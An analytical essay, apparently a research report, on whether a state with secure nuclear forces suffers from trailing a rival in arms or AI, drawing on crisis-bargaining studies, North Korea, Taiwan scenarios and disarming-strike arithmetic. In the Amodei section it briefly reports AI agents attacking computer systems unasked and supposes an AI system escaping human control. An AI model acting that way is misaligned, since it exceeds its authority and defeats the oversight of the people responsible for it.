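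Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would observe the old limits as long as Washington did (Associated Press, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, 2026). Little has happened since. On 28 September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

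Russia and the United States could both deploy more weapons without building new ones, by taking warheads out of storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200–300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 to its land-based missiles and realistically 400–500 to its submarines, though the theoretical maximum is higher. Each country could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers.

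On these figures, Russia could roughly keep pace at first. A longer competition would favour the United States, whose economy is twelve times as large, so Russia had good reason to offer to keep the limits. Its offer fits the view that a weaker state with a secure arsenal has little to gain from an arms race. But the same government had earlier suspended inspections to pressure Washington over Ukraine. It apparently felt safe enough to give up some knowledge of American forces.

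### North Korea's extreme case

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a "1,000-fold economic advantage" over North Korea but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. His number is close. The South Korean central bank estimates North Korea's national income at $33.79 billion, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). South Korea's economy was worth $1.87 trillion in 2025 (The Korea Times, 2026) and the American economy about $30.8 trillion, which together is roughly 970 times North Korea's income. Nearly all of this advantage is American, since South Korea's economy alone is about 56 times as large as the North's. The estimate for North Korea is rough because its government publishes very little economic data.

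South Korea spent $47.8 billion on its armed forces in 2025, more than North Korea's entire national income that year. SIPRI reports that much of the recent increase in spending went to missile defences, weapons for a pre-emptive strike and forces for retaliation. A pre-emptive strike would aim to destroy North Korean missiles before they could be launched, so Pyongyang has a stronger reason than Moscow to fear for its deterrent.

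North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has since tested missiles that could reach the United States. Most of its missiles move by road, but the country is small and has few good roads, and American and South Korean sensors monitor it closely. It has no proven force of missile submarines. A law passed in 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system, presumably because North Korea's leaders fear that such an attack could succeed.

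North Korea's nuclear force is more dangerous to its neighbours than to the United States. A short-range missile can reach Seoul, so an attacker would have to find the short-range launchers as well as the long-range ones. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles. That system would not protect Seoul from missiles launched just across the border. North Korea can therefore deter an attack even if it cannot be sure of hitting an American city, as long as the United States cares about South Korean lives.

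The United States and South Korea have not invaded North Korea or bombed its nuclear sites since its first nuclear test in 2006, but they did not do so in the decades between the Korean War and that test either. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing a reactor and held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed many people in Seoul. China is also a treaty ally of North Korea and fought for it in the Korean War. Nuclear weapons have added to North Korea's protection, but we cannot tell how much from the lack of an invasion.

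North Korea's rivals have put pressure on it in other ways. The UN Security Council imposed severe economic sanctions in 2017, and in 2024 the country's trade was worth only $2.70 billion, less than 1 per cent of South Korea's, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. The sanctions hurt the economy, but neither they nor three meetings between Trump and Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019 persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. By 2025 the economy had recovered to above its 2017 level, helped by arms production for Russia and trade with China.

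North Korea's leaders have accepted an economic gap with South Korea that almost any other government would consider disastrous. The average North Korean earns 3.6 per cent as much as the average South Korean. The leaders still insist on a strong deterrent, and Perry World House sees no sign that they want to slow the development of new delivery systems. They also treat knowledge of the economic gap as a threat to their rule. A 2020 law punishes watching South Korean films and television with long prison sentences, and distributing them with death in some cases.

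## Whether the stronger nuclear power wins crises

If a stronger rival can regularly win concessions in crises, falling behind harms a state even if it has a secure second-strike capability and is never invaded. Since the late 2000s, political scientists have statistically tested Jervis's prediction that neither the nuclear nor the conventional balance would matter much in crises, and their results conflict.

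The dispute has become more urgent as China's arsenal grows, because some American strategists want nuclear superiority to make China and Russia back down. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) rejects both the logic of that proposal and the historical evidence for it. Much of the evidence comes from a few crises that researchers have counted in different ways.

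### Kroenig's 26 pairs

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, began with the same theory of brinkmanship as Jervis but reached a different conclusion. He reasoned that a state with more warheads than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war and would therefore accept a greater risk of one. He tested this on 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, using mostly records from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project. The crises involved 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents, and he counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. He scored a state 1 if it won and 0 if the crisis ended in its defeat, a stalemate or a compromise.

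The side with the larger arsenal won more often, even after Kroenig controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability, the stakes and the way states enter crises. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found the result much less certain. The two observations in each pair, one for each state, are not independent, since an American victory over the Soviet Union means the Soviets did not beat the Americans. Kroenig's method allowed for this, but an error in his data file put the observations into 17 groups instead of 26.

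The correction affects the *p*-value, which is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none really exists. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Kroenig's original value of 0.003 rose to 0.039 with the right groups and to 0.072 with a better adjustment for small samples. The association also lost significance when Higgins and colleagues removed Britain and France, which were American allies and hardly separate contestants. A value of 0.072 is weak support for buying more warheads, though it does not show that superiority is useless.

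The data also cannot separate nuclear strength from conventional strength. The side with more warheads was also the stronger conventional power in every pair except the United States and the Soviet Union in the crises over Angola and Afghanistan. A regression can estimate how a state with a large arsenal and a weak army would fare, but the estimate would rest on almost no actual cases. Even if stronger states won because of their armies, lagging states would still have lost, which would count against Jervis because he expected the conventional balance to matter little too.

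Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent association between winning and having a secure second-strike capability. It was significant in all but two of the versions they tried, whereas superiority was significant in none. This fits the argument that a state should worry about whether its weapons would survive an attack, not whether it has as many as its rival. But the finding comes from the same 26 pairs, and Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

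### Demands to change the status quo

A state can win a crisis by keeping what it has (deterrence) or by taking something new (compellence). Todd Sechser pointed out that the ICB records do not distinguish between deterrent and compellent threats. His *Militarized Compellent Threats* introduced a dataset containing only compellent ones. A lagging state has more to fear from compellence, because a rival would use it to turn a lead into territory or policy concessions.

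Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, counting a threat as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states, even after allowing for possible selection effects. In their later book, nuclear-armed states made 50 of the threats and succeeded with 10, or 20 per cent. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of that book, notes that states without nuclear weapons had a higher success rate.

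Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion. Using them to take territory would destroy what the attacker wants, and using them as punishment would probably turn other countries against the attacker. Challengers also rarely have vital interests at stake, and they usually have enough conventional force to carry out their threats without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that a larger arsenal did not help challengers coerce nuclear-armed targets either. Avey summarizes their book as finding that nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help states deter but not compel, largely because defenders are more resolved.

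If that is right, Kroenig could also be partly right, because some of the victories he counted may have been successful defences. A stronger state might then be better at holding its position but still unable to take much from a weaker one. That would reassure a lagging state that is satisfied with what it has, but not one that wants to change the status quo.

According to *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), an older study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal examined 79 pairs of opponents in 36 crises. It found that states with nuclear weapons did better against opponents without them, but that this advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them.

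In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller studied whether nuclear weapons prevent fighting. Earlier work had found that two nuclear-armed states were millions of times less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. Bell and Miller reanalyzed the data with more suitable methods and found no significant difference in wars or in smaller clashes. Pairs with only one nuclear-armed state did have more low-level conflict, which Bell and Miller attributed to nuclear-armed states pursuing wider interests. The lack of a significant difference does not show that deterrence fails, because there have been so few pairs of nuclear-armed states, and wars are so rare, that even a strong deterrent effect could be hard to detect.

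### How big a lead, and in what?

Kroenig's main test counts a state as superior whether it has one more warhead than its opponent or fifty times as many. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin instead tried every possible threshold. They compared the two sides in each pair of opponents in International Crisis Behavior (ICB) crises up to 2010, repeating the test as they raised the ratio of warheads required for superiority.

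Sukin's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) reports a significant advantage for the stronger side, like Kroenig's, when a lead of one weapon counts as superiority. The advantage vanished when the analysis included only crises in which one side had at least twice as many weapons. At still higher ratios, the stronger side did worse than the weaker one. When it had at least eighteen times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred it 82 per cent of the time, and states with a fifty-fold lead always failed. Large leads gave no dependable advantage under any of six ways of scoring the outcomes.

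The direction of these results is more convincing than the percentages, because each increase in the threshold leaves fewer crises. The 82 per cent figure could represent as few as nine out of eleven crises. The United States now has about six times as many warheads as China, well into the range where Fanlo and Sukin found no benefit. But most of the crises they studied took place during the Cold War, and few involved China.

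Warhead counts may also be the wrong measure of nuclear superiority. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, repeated two prominent studies with new data and found that their results depended on how the nuclear balance was measured. In 1972, for example, the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States led in MIRVs, so a researcher could reasonably have called either country superior. Depending on that choice, a crisis that year would have supported opposite conclusions about whether the stronger power wins.

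Even a simple count of each side's weapons can be impossible. Estimates of India's arsenal around 2000 ranged from effectively zero to 90 weapons, and estimates of Pakistan's from 24 to 90. Higgins and colleagues reran Kroenig's simplest comparison with India ahead, Pakistan ahead, and neither ahead. Superiority was significantly associated with victory only in the version that put India ahead.

Leaders faced the same uncertainty. Logan concludes from American and Soviet archives and interviews that officials often had poor information about the other side's forces and judged the balance in inconsistent and subjective ways. A rival's advantage can frighten a government only if the government believes it exists, and a mistaken belief might have the same effect.

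An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book describes a more basic objection from Charles Glaser. Kroenig measures advantage partly by how many warheads each side could launch and how many people it could kill. These figures are a poor guide to bargaining if leaders regard losing a few cities as nearly as bad as losing many, a premise that also arises in the dispute over damage limitation.

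### Disputes that never become crises

Governments choose which disputes to fight over, so the crises in these datasets are not a random sample of disputes. Suppose a strong state makes demands in 100 disputes. In 80 of them, the weaker state cares little and gives way quietly. In the other 20, it cares a great deal and lets a crisis develop, and the strong state wins only 5. Researchers who count only crises will find that the strong state won 25 per cent of them, although it got what it wanted in 85 per cent of all the disputes.

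Fanlo and Sukin argue in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* that a vastly weaker state will give in before a crisis begins unless giving in also threatens its existence. The weaker states that do enter crises are therefore unusually determined, which explains why they do so well. But this also implies that large arsenals may win concessions that never appear in the data, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reassure a lagging state.

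A similar difficulty arose when Kroenig argued that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed because conventional strength made no difference in them either. They replied that bargaining theory predicts this, because both sides have already taken visible military strength into account before one threatens the other. But the same reasoning could also explain why nuclear weapons seem not to matter.

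Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, used new data on strategic forces and found that a larger arsenal did not make nuclear-armed opponents less likely to start a crisis. The result held under several measures of the nuclear balance. Because governments can assess that balance before they start a crisis, the finding counts against a large benefit from superiority that crisis outcomes don't reveal. It does not rule one out, because the data would not show a weaker state quietly granting a demand without a crisis.

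Downes and Glaser use selection effects to explain why the same kind of threat sometimes works and sometimes fails. When both sides can see a nuclear threat coming, the states that stay in the dispute tend to be well matched in commitment and capability. The outcome then depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis, so it can't be predicted from their arsenals. When a threat surprises the target, the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account, so a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat.

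Sechser and Fuhrmann also argue that most cases in the large datasets are irrelevant because nobody made a nuclear threat in them. By their count, states have made only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, in nine cases, and three plausibly succeeded: the US threats against Japan in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1962, and the second Soviet threat against China in 1969. They accept 1962 and 1969 as exceptions to their argument, though they call the Soviet success in 1969 "feeble". Two or three exceptions matter a great deal among only ten threats.

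In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Julia Macdonald argue that nuclear crises follow different logics, so results shift with the choice of cases and methods. This is another reason not to expect one answer, since an average over all crises may not describe any of them well.

### Who won the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962 the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and the Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba. The crisis is a clear victory for the stronger side if only that removal counts. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Soviet leaders achieved their goal if they mainly wanted to protect Cuba, but not if they wanted missiles close to the United States. Jervis wrote in 1988 that the more historians learned about the crisis, the more it looked like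 a compromise, and Downes and Glaser credit both sides with some success.

Kroenig's scoring gives each side 0 for a compromise and 1 if both succeed. Either score would mean that the Cuban crisis no longer favoured the stronger side. As a simplified example, suppose that 15 crises, including Cuba, had a single winner, and that the stronger side won 12 of them. If arsenals made no difference, the stronger side would have a 50% chance of winning each crisis.

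| How Cuba counts | Stronger side's record | Chance of a record at least this lopsided in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| American victory | 12 of 15 | 3.5% |
| Compromise, or success for both | 11 of 14 | 5.7% |
| Soviet victory | 11 of 15 | 11.8% |

One judgement about the Cuban missile crisis moves the result across the usual 5 per cent significance level. In Downes and Glaser's count, the success rate of nuclear compellent threats falls from 30 to 20 per cent if Cuba was not a success. In Fanlo and Sukin's tests, the crisis, an American victory, drops out once the threshold passes a ratio of about eight. This may partly explain why very large leads look so unhelpful.

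Kroenig changed two of the ICB project's scores. He rescored the Korean War from a Soviet victory to a stalemate, and the 1969 border fighting between the Soviet Union and China from a stalemate to a Soviet victory. Both changes favour his argument, because the Soviet Union had a smaller arsenal than the United States in 1950 and a larger one than China in 1969. It is hard to call the 1969 outcome a Soviet victory, because Chinese troops could stay on the disputed island of Zhenbao after the settlement.

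Higgins and colleagues tested how confident a reader must be in such choices by simulating datasets in which each of their proposed corrections had some chance of replacing Kroenig's version. With only the two changed scores in dispute, the association lost significance even at the 10 per cent level once the original ICB scores had about an even chance of being right. With all seven proposed corrections, a 5 per cent chance for each was enough. The p-value was already 0.072 before any of these changes, so a small increase could push it above 0.10.

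### Leads in technology

These studies provide only indirect evidence about a technological lead, because they count warheads and use broad indicators of military strength. Those measures would miss the advantage of a state with better software or sensors but no more weapons or soldiers.

Past crises give little reason to think that a technological lead would win crises by making the leading state less afraid of nuclear war, as long as its rival could still retaliate. Even a large advantage in warheads, which adds to the damage a state can do, has not reliably produced victories. A lead that adds no warheads and leaves the rival's weapons safe should not produce them more reliably by reducing the leading state's fear of war.

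The evidence is less reassuring about conventional fighting. In Kroenig's data, conventional strength, which better technology can increase, may account for many of the stronger side's victories. But *Threading the Needle* predicts that successful conventional coercion will be rare, because the limits that keep a conflict from escalating also make it harder to win. The target can tighten those limits by threatening to use nuclear weapons early, as Pakistan did with its short-range missiles.

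The 1945 threat against Japan is the closest of the ten compellent threats to a case of sudden technological lead, because the United States revealed a weapon that Japanese leaders had not accounted for. But Japan was already losing the war and could not retaliate in kind, so its surrender is weak evidence of how a state with a secure second-strike capability would respond to a similar shock.

A technological lead may also be harder to use in bargaining because it is harder to see. American and Soviet leaders misjudged each other's forces even though satellites could photograph silos and airfields. A state cannot frighten a rival with a new capability it keeps hidden, but demonstrating the capability gives the rival a chance to find a countermeasure.

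## A rival's AI lead when retaliation remains possible

Suppose one state gains a large AI lead, meaning an advantage in building or using AI systems that its rival cannot quickly match, but enough of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive any attack for it to retaliate. The leader might have a richer economy, better drones and more capable hackers. Winter-Levy argued on 80,000 Hours that there would still be a limit to what the leader could force the rival to do. A demand that threatened the rival's territory or the survival of its government would risk nuclear escalation, however large the lead. He and Lalwani conclude that the stakes of the AI race depend on whether deterrence survives.

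In the AI debate, *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. Winter-Levy thinks the term conflates several things. A state with far better technology can still fail to control its opponent, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A state can also choose not to use a great military advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, but its leaders did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because they thought the American public would not tolerate it.

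These examples are only partly reassuring. The United States had few bombs in the late 1940s, so its leaders may also have doubted that an attack would succeed. The Taliban eventually won in Afghanistan, but only after losing power for almost twenty years, which few governments would call tolerable. A nuclear-armed state that trails in AI is better protected than the Taliban were because it can deter an invasion instead of having to outlast an occupation.

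### Pressure without nuclear threats

The podcast's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a state with vastly superior AI could coerce a nuclear-armed rival by economic, information or cyber means. Winter-Levy accepted that new forms of competition might bypass nuclear weapons. But he noted that North Korea has resisted much richer rivals, and called the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

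North Korea is unusual because it trades so little that it has less to lose from sanctions. China and the United States have much more to lose, but they can also retaliate. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as having a "chokehold" over critical raw materials. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A country that is behind in AI but controls something its rival needs can deter some economic pressure without making nuclear threats.

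Governments have rarely given in to cyberattacks and information operations, but they may still have suffered considerable harm. A government whose power grid fails for a week may refuse every demand that follows, but its citizens will still go without electricity. AI could also make such attacks more effective. A nuclear deterrent probably limits only the worst of them. An attacker would have to worry about the response to a cyberattack that killed thousands of people, but it could hardly expect a nuclear response to propaganda, especially if the victim did not know who was behind it.

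### American and Chinese AI in late 2026

China is currently behind. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, estimates that American models lead by six to nine months. He thinks the lead could be about 18 months if Chinese developers could not *distil* American models (train their own models on the outputs). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, puts the lead at nine months, up from three to six. That month, Washington and American companies had moved to restrict distillation and Chinese access to Nvidia chips. Chhabra is not a neutral judge, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his estimate is close to Parekh's.

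The gap in computing power is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites can mislead, but chip production shows a similar gap. Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than its American competitor Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power.

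China looks stronger on broader measures. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, including data centres that do little AI work. ByteDance's Doubao, the Chinese counterpart of ChatGPT, has 345 million monthly users. China is also expanding its electricity supply quickly, which could help it narrow the gap (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*).

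A follower in China's position can therefore expect to match most of the leader's models within a year. But until it has more chips, it can run fewer copies of its models at once and fewer experiments to improve them. Its lag in model quality is much smaller than the Soviet Union's lag in computing in the 1980s, but it could matter more if AI progresses fast enough for nine months to make a large difference.

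### What a threat of retaliation can protect

A state that keeps its deterrent could still lose a lot. The more it would suffer by giving in, the easier it is for a rival to believe that the state would risk nuclear war.

| What the follower could lose | Would a nuclear threat be believable? | What else could protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own territory or system of government | Yes | Conventional forces |
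| A treaty ally | Sometimes, especially if the follower has troops there | The ally's own forces |
| A regional war over a partner or disputed territory | Doubtful, unless defeat would endanger the follower's government | Local defences |
| Freedom from pressure on lesser issues | No | The ability to retaliate in kind |
| Markets | No | Cheaper or better products |
| Influence over international rules | No | Coalitions and a large share of the market |

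An ally may leave without anyone attacking it. Suppose China led in AI and an American ally bought Chinese systems to run its ports, hospitals and army. The ally might gradually become unwilling to oppose China. The United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a software contract, but it could offer the ally a better deal or threaten to withdraw American troops.

A country could also lose influence over AI rules and standards without facing a military threat. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules and norms that govern it. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated the supply of AI technology, models used around the world might reflect the Chinese Communist Party's values.

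But a country that is behind in research can still win markets. Chinese companies have released cheap models that anyone can download and that are nearly as good as the best American ones. Rhodium Group thinks this strategy, along with China's position in wireless networks and manufacturing, makes China the default supplier of infrastructure for AI in machines and connected industries, especially in developing countries that want to industrialise. If the strategy succeeds, China could trail in the most advanced models and still have more influence than the United States over the way much of the world uses AI.

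Pressure on lesser issues is dangerous because the losses can add up. Suppose a follower would lose 1,000 in a nuclear disaster and values each of twenty disputes at 5. It should give way in any one dispute once the nuclear risk of resisting exceeds about 0.5 per cent. Giving way in all twenty would lose it 100, yet if the rival had demanded everything at once, it should have accepted a risk of up to about 9 per cent to resist. Jervis expected defenders to resist small demands for this reason. But resisting all of them is hard if the rival can use AI to apply pressure in many places at the same time, through customs delays, cyberattacks or drones near a disputed island.

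### A war over Taiwan

In a war over Taiwan, what the threat of nuclear retaliation could protect would depend heavily on which state was behind in AI. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so losing access to them would make it harder for the state that was behind to catch up.

The earlier formula for a dispute settled by a local battle can show the effect of an AI lead. Suppose the United States values the outcome at 150 and China at 300, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear disaster. Each side multiplies its stake by its chance of winning the battle. In one version, the Communist Party also expects to lose 500 if China backs down or is defeated, because it fears being driven from power.

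| Who leads in AI | China's chance of winning the battle | Highest nuclear risk the United States will accept | Highest nuclear risk China will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 7% | 13% |
| United States | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| United States, and defeat threatens the party's rule | 20% | 11% | 24% |
| China | 80% | 3% | 19% |

If neither side has an AI lead, China should hold out longer than the United States because it cares more about the outcome. An American lead would let the United States hold out longer instead, even though China's nuclear forces are as safe as before. China might have to give up an invasion or a blockade, but it would not lose its independence. The American advantage disappears if Chinese leaders expect defeat to end their rule, so an American government that wanted to exploit its lead would need to give them a way to stop fighting and stay in power.

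If China led instead, the United States would probably give way early. Its arsenal would still protect Hawaii and California, but Taiwan would probably fall, and Japan and South Korea would have new reasons to doubt American promises. The figures are invented, and a losing state might not accept the result of the battle. But the United States would face the same basic problem with different numbers, because much of what it could lose in Asia belongs to other countries, and a threat of nuclear retaliation is less believable when made on their behalf.

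A country that is behind in AI might also act before its position gets worse. In a March 2025 report cited in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan if its leaders believed American companies were close to building AI with general human-level abilities. A secure deterrent would give those leaders little reason to fear conquest, but they might still fear losing their last good chance to take the island.

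### Amodei's case against falling behind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but still considers a Chinese lead unacceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI faster, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

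But Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Communist Party, according to Bauschard, who quotes the passage. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese developers to run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that if they avoided disaster, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

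*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Amodei says he agrees with Bessent about the danger.

Nuclear deterrence does not address Amodei's worry about safety, because a threat of retaliation can dissuade a government from attacking but cannot prevent an accident. American submarines would be of no use if a powerful Chinese system escaped human control.

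His military argument is also strong when applied to democracies without nuclear weapons. A state with far better drones might defeat Taiwan, or perhaps even Japan, without attacking American territory. Some of these countries depend on an American promise to fight for them, and a large Chinese lead in conventional weapons would make that promise more dangerous to keep. A lead in AI might also grow. If the best AI systems help build better ones, a country that starts nine months behind may end up years behind, with no reason to expect to catch up.

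The argument is weaker for the United States itself, because better Chinese drones would not stop American missiles from reaching Chinese cities. Bauschard also asks how a lead in models would become military power, since a country still has to obtain minerals, build factories, make drones and train people to use them. China might have more effective drones than the United States without better models, or it might have better models but too few drones.

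A Chinese AI system could escape control even if China were in second place, and developers desperate to catch up may be especially tempted to skip tests. If American companies slowed down, they would have more time for their own safety work, but Chinese companies would not become more careful unless they slowed down too.

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes Amodei's earlier proposal for how democracies should use an AI lead of their own. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Under his proposal, the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it in their interest to "give up competing". As long as China could retaliate, it could refuse this bargain. The coalition could withhold technology and trade, but it could not safely use its military superiority to make China accept.

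### When a lead would be decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must be the first to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They identify two conditions that must hold for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage.

- **A rapid leap in military capability.** If the improvement were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and keep up. If they saw early on that one project was going to succeed, they could also interfere with it.
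- **The ability to undermine nuclear deterrents.** The leader would have to leave its nuclear-armed rivals unable to make a credible threat of retaliation.

A rival's AI lead puts a nuclear state at a decisive disadvantage only if it removes that state's ability to retaliate, and does so before the state can adapt. A sudden leap in drones and cyberweapons could let the rival win regional wars, but the losing state would keep its missiles. If AI made missiles easier to find over many years, their owner would have time to hide them better or build more.

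Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states that have superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough AI lead could end mutual assured destruction. Such claims depend on whether AI can find submarines and mobile launchers or disable command systems. If the follower's deterrent survives, the leader will not have complete dominance.

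Katzke and Futerman think the same two conditions make racing extremely dangerous. A state that expected its rival's project to disarm it would have good reason to attack that project before it was finished. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a small group of people enormous power over their fellow citizens.

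Supporters of a race have a problem whether or not superintelligence would be decisive. Racing towards it could start a war or destroy the winner if it would be, and a state with a secure deterrent can survive coming second if it would not. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival, and a government that also cares about its allies and markets has other reasons to stay ahead. They do point out that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to build superintelligence.

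### The price of racing

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he would limit any slowdown by companies to the length of the American lead, which Chhabra puts at six to nine months. Companies could therefore gain nine months at most by themselves. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that lengthened the lead, and Amodei supports both. If the United States could tolerate being behind for a while, it could take the full two years without waiting for either.

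Whether a state should race depends on how much it would lose by falling behind. Suppose racing cuts its chance of falling behind from 50 to 20 per cent, but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an AI disaster that would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The added danger is an expected loss of 50. If the state would also lose 1,000 by falling behind, because the winner could dictate terms, racing would avoid an expected loss of 300 and be worthwhile. If it would lose only 100, in influence and trade, racing would avoid an expected loss of just 30 and would not be worth the danger.

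With these numbers, racing makes sense only if the loss from falling behind would be greater than about 167. A government that expected to lose Taiwan and several alliances might well put its loss higher than that. A secure deterrent therefore weakens the case for accepting safety risks to stay ahead, most of all for a state mainly concerned with its own survival.

Secure nuclear forces could also make an agreement to slow down easier to reach. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. A state in a trust dilemma needs some confidence that its rival is holding back before it will do the same. It needs less confidence if it would lose only some influence, and not its independence, should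 the rival cheat.

So far, neither government seems willing to accept being behind. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks worry that China is eroding America's lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, Chinese leaders do not believe that their several hundred warheads make an American lead tolerable.

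Governments' public statements can make this worse. Lalwani advises officials to be careful about discussing the need to race or describing AI as a wonder weapon, because such talk could intensify nuclear competition. If Chinese leaders hear that nothing else will matter once one side pulls ahead in AI, they have reason to wonder whether Washington expects their deterrent to survive.

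## A rival's AI lead that could threaten retaliation itself

If a state trails in AI, its nuclear weapons protect it only while its rival cannot prevent retaliation. AI might help the leading state do so by finding submarines or mobile launchers, shooting down the missiles that survive an attack, or stopping the order to launch. AI would add less to the threat against silos, because attackers already know where they are.

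### How close to perfect an attack must be

Suppose the leader tries to disarm a follower that has 300 warheads, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the leader's chance of destroying each warhead improves to 99.9 per cent, the chance that none survives rises to about 74 per cent, which still leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 300, the leader would have to miss no more than about one warhead in 30,000 on average.

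Missile defence can partly compensate for an attack that leaves some warheads intact. If an attack destroys 99 per cent of the warheads and a defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, each original warhead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving, the same as if the attack alone had destroyed 99.9 per cent.

In a real attack, failures to destroy weapons would tend to occur together. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses the submarine misses all of them. A single mistake can also spare many weapons in different places, for example if the follower has a type of decoy that is new to the leader's software.

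| How the attack can fail | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | What a failure might leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each warhead has a separate 1% chance of escaping | 3 | 5% | A few warheads |
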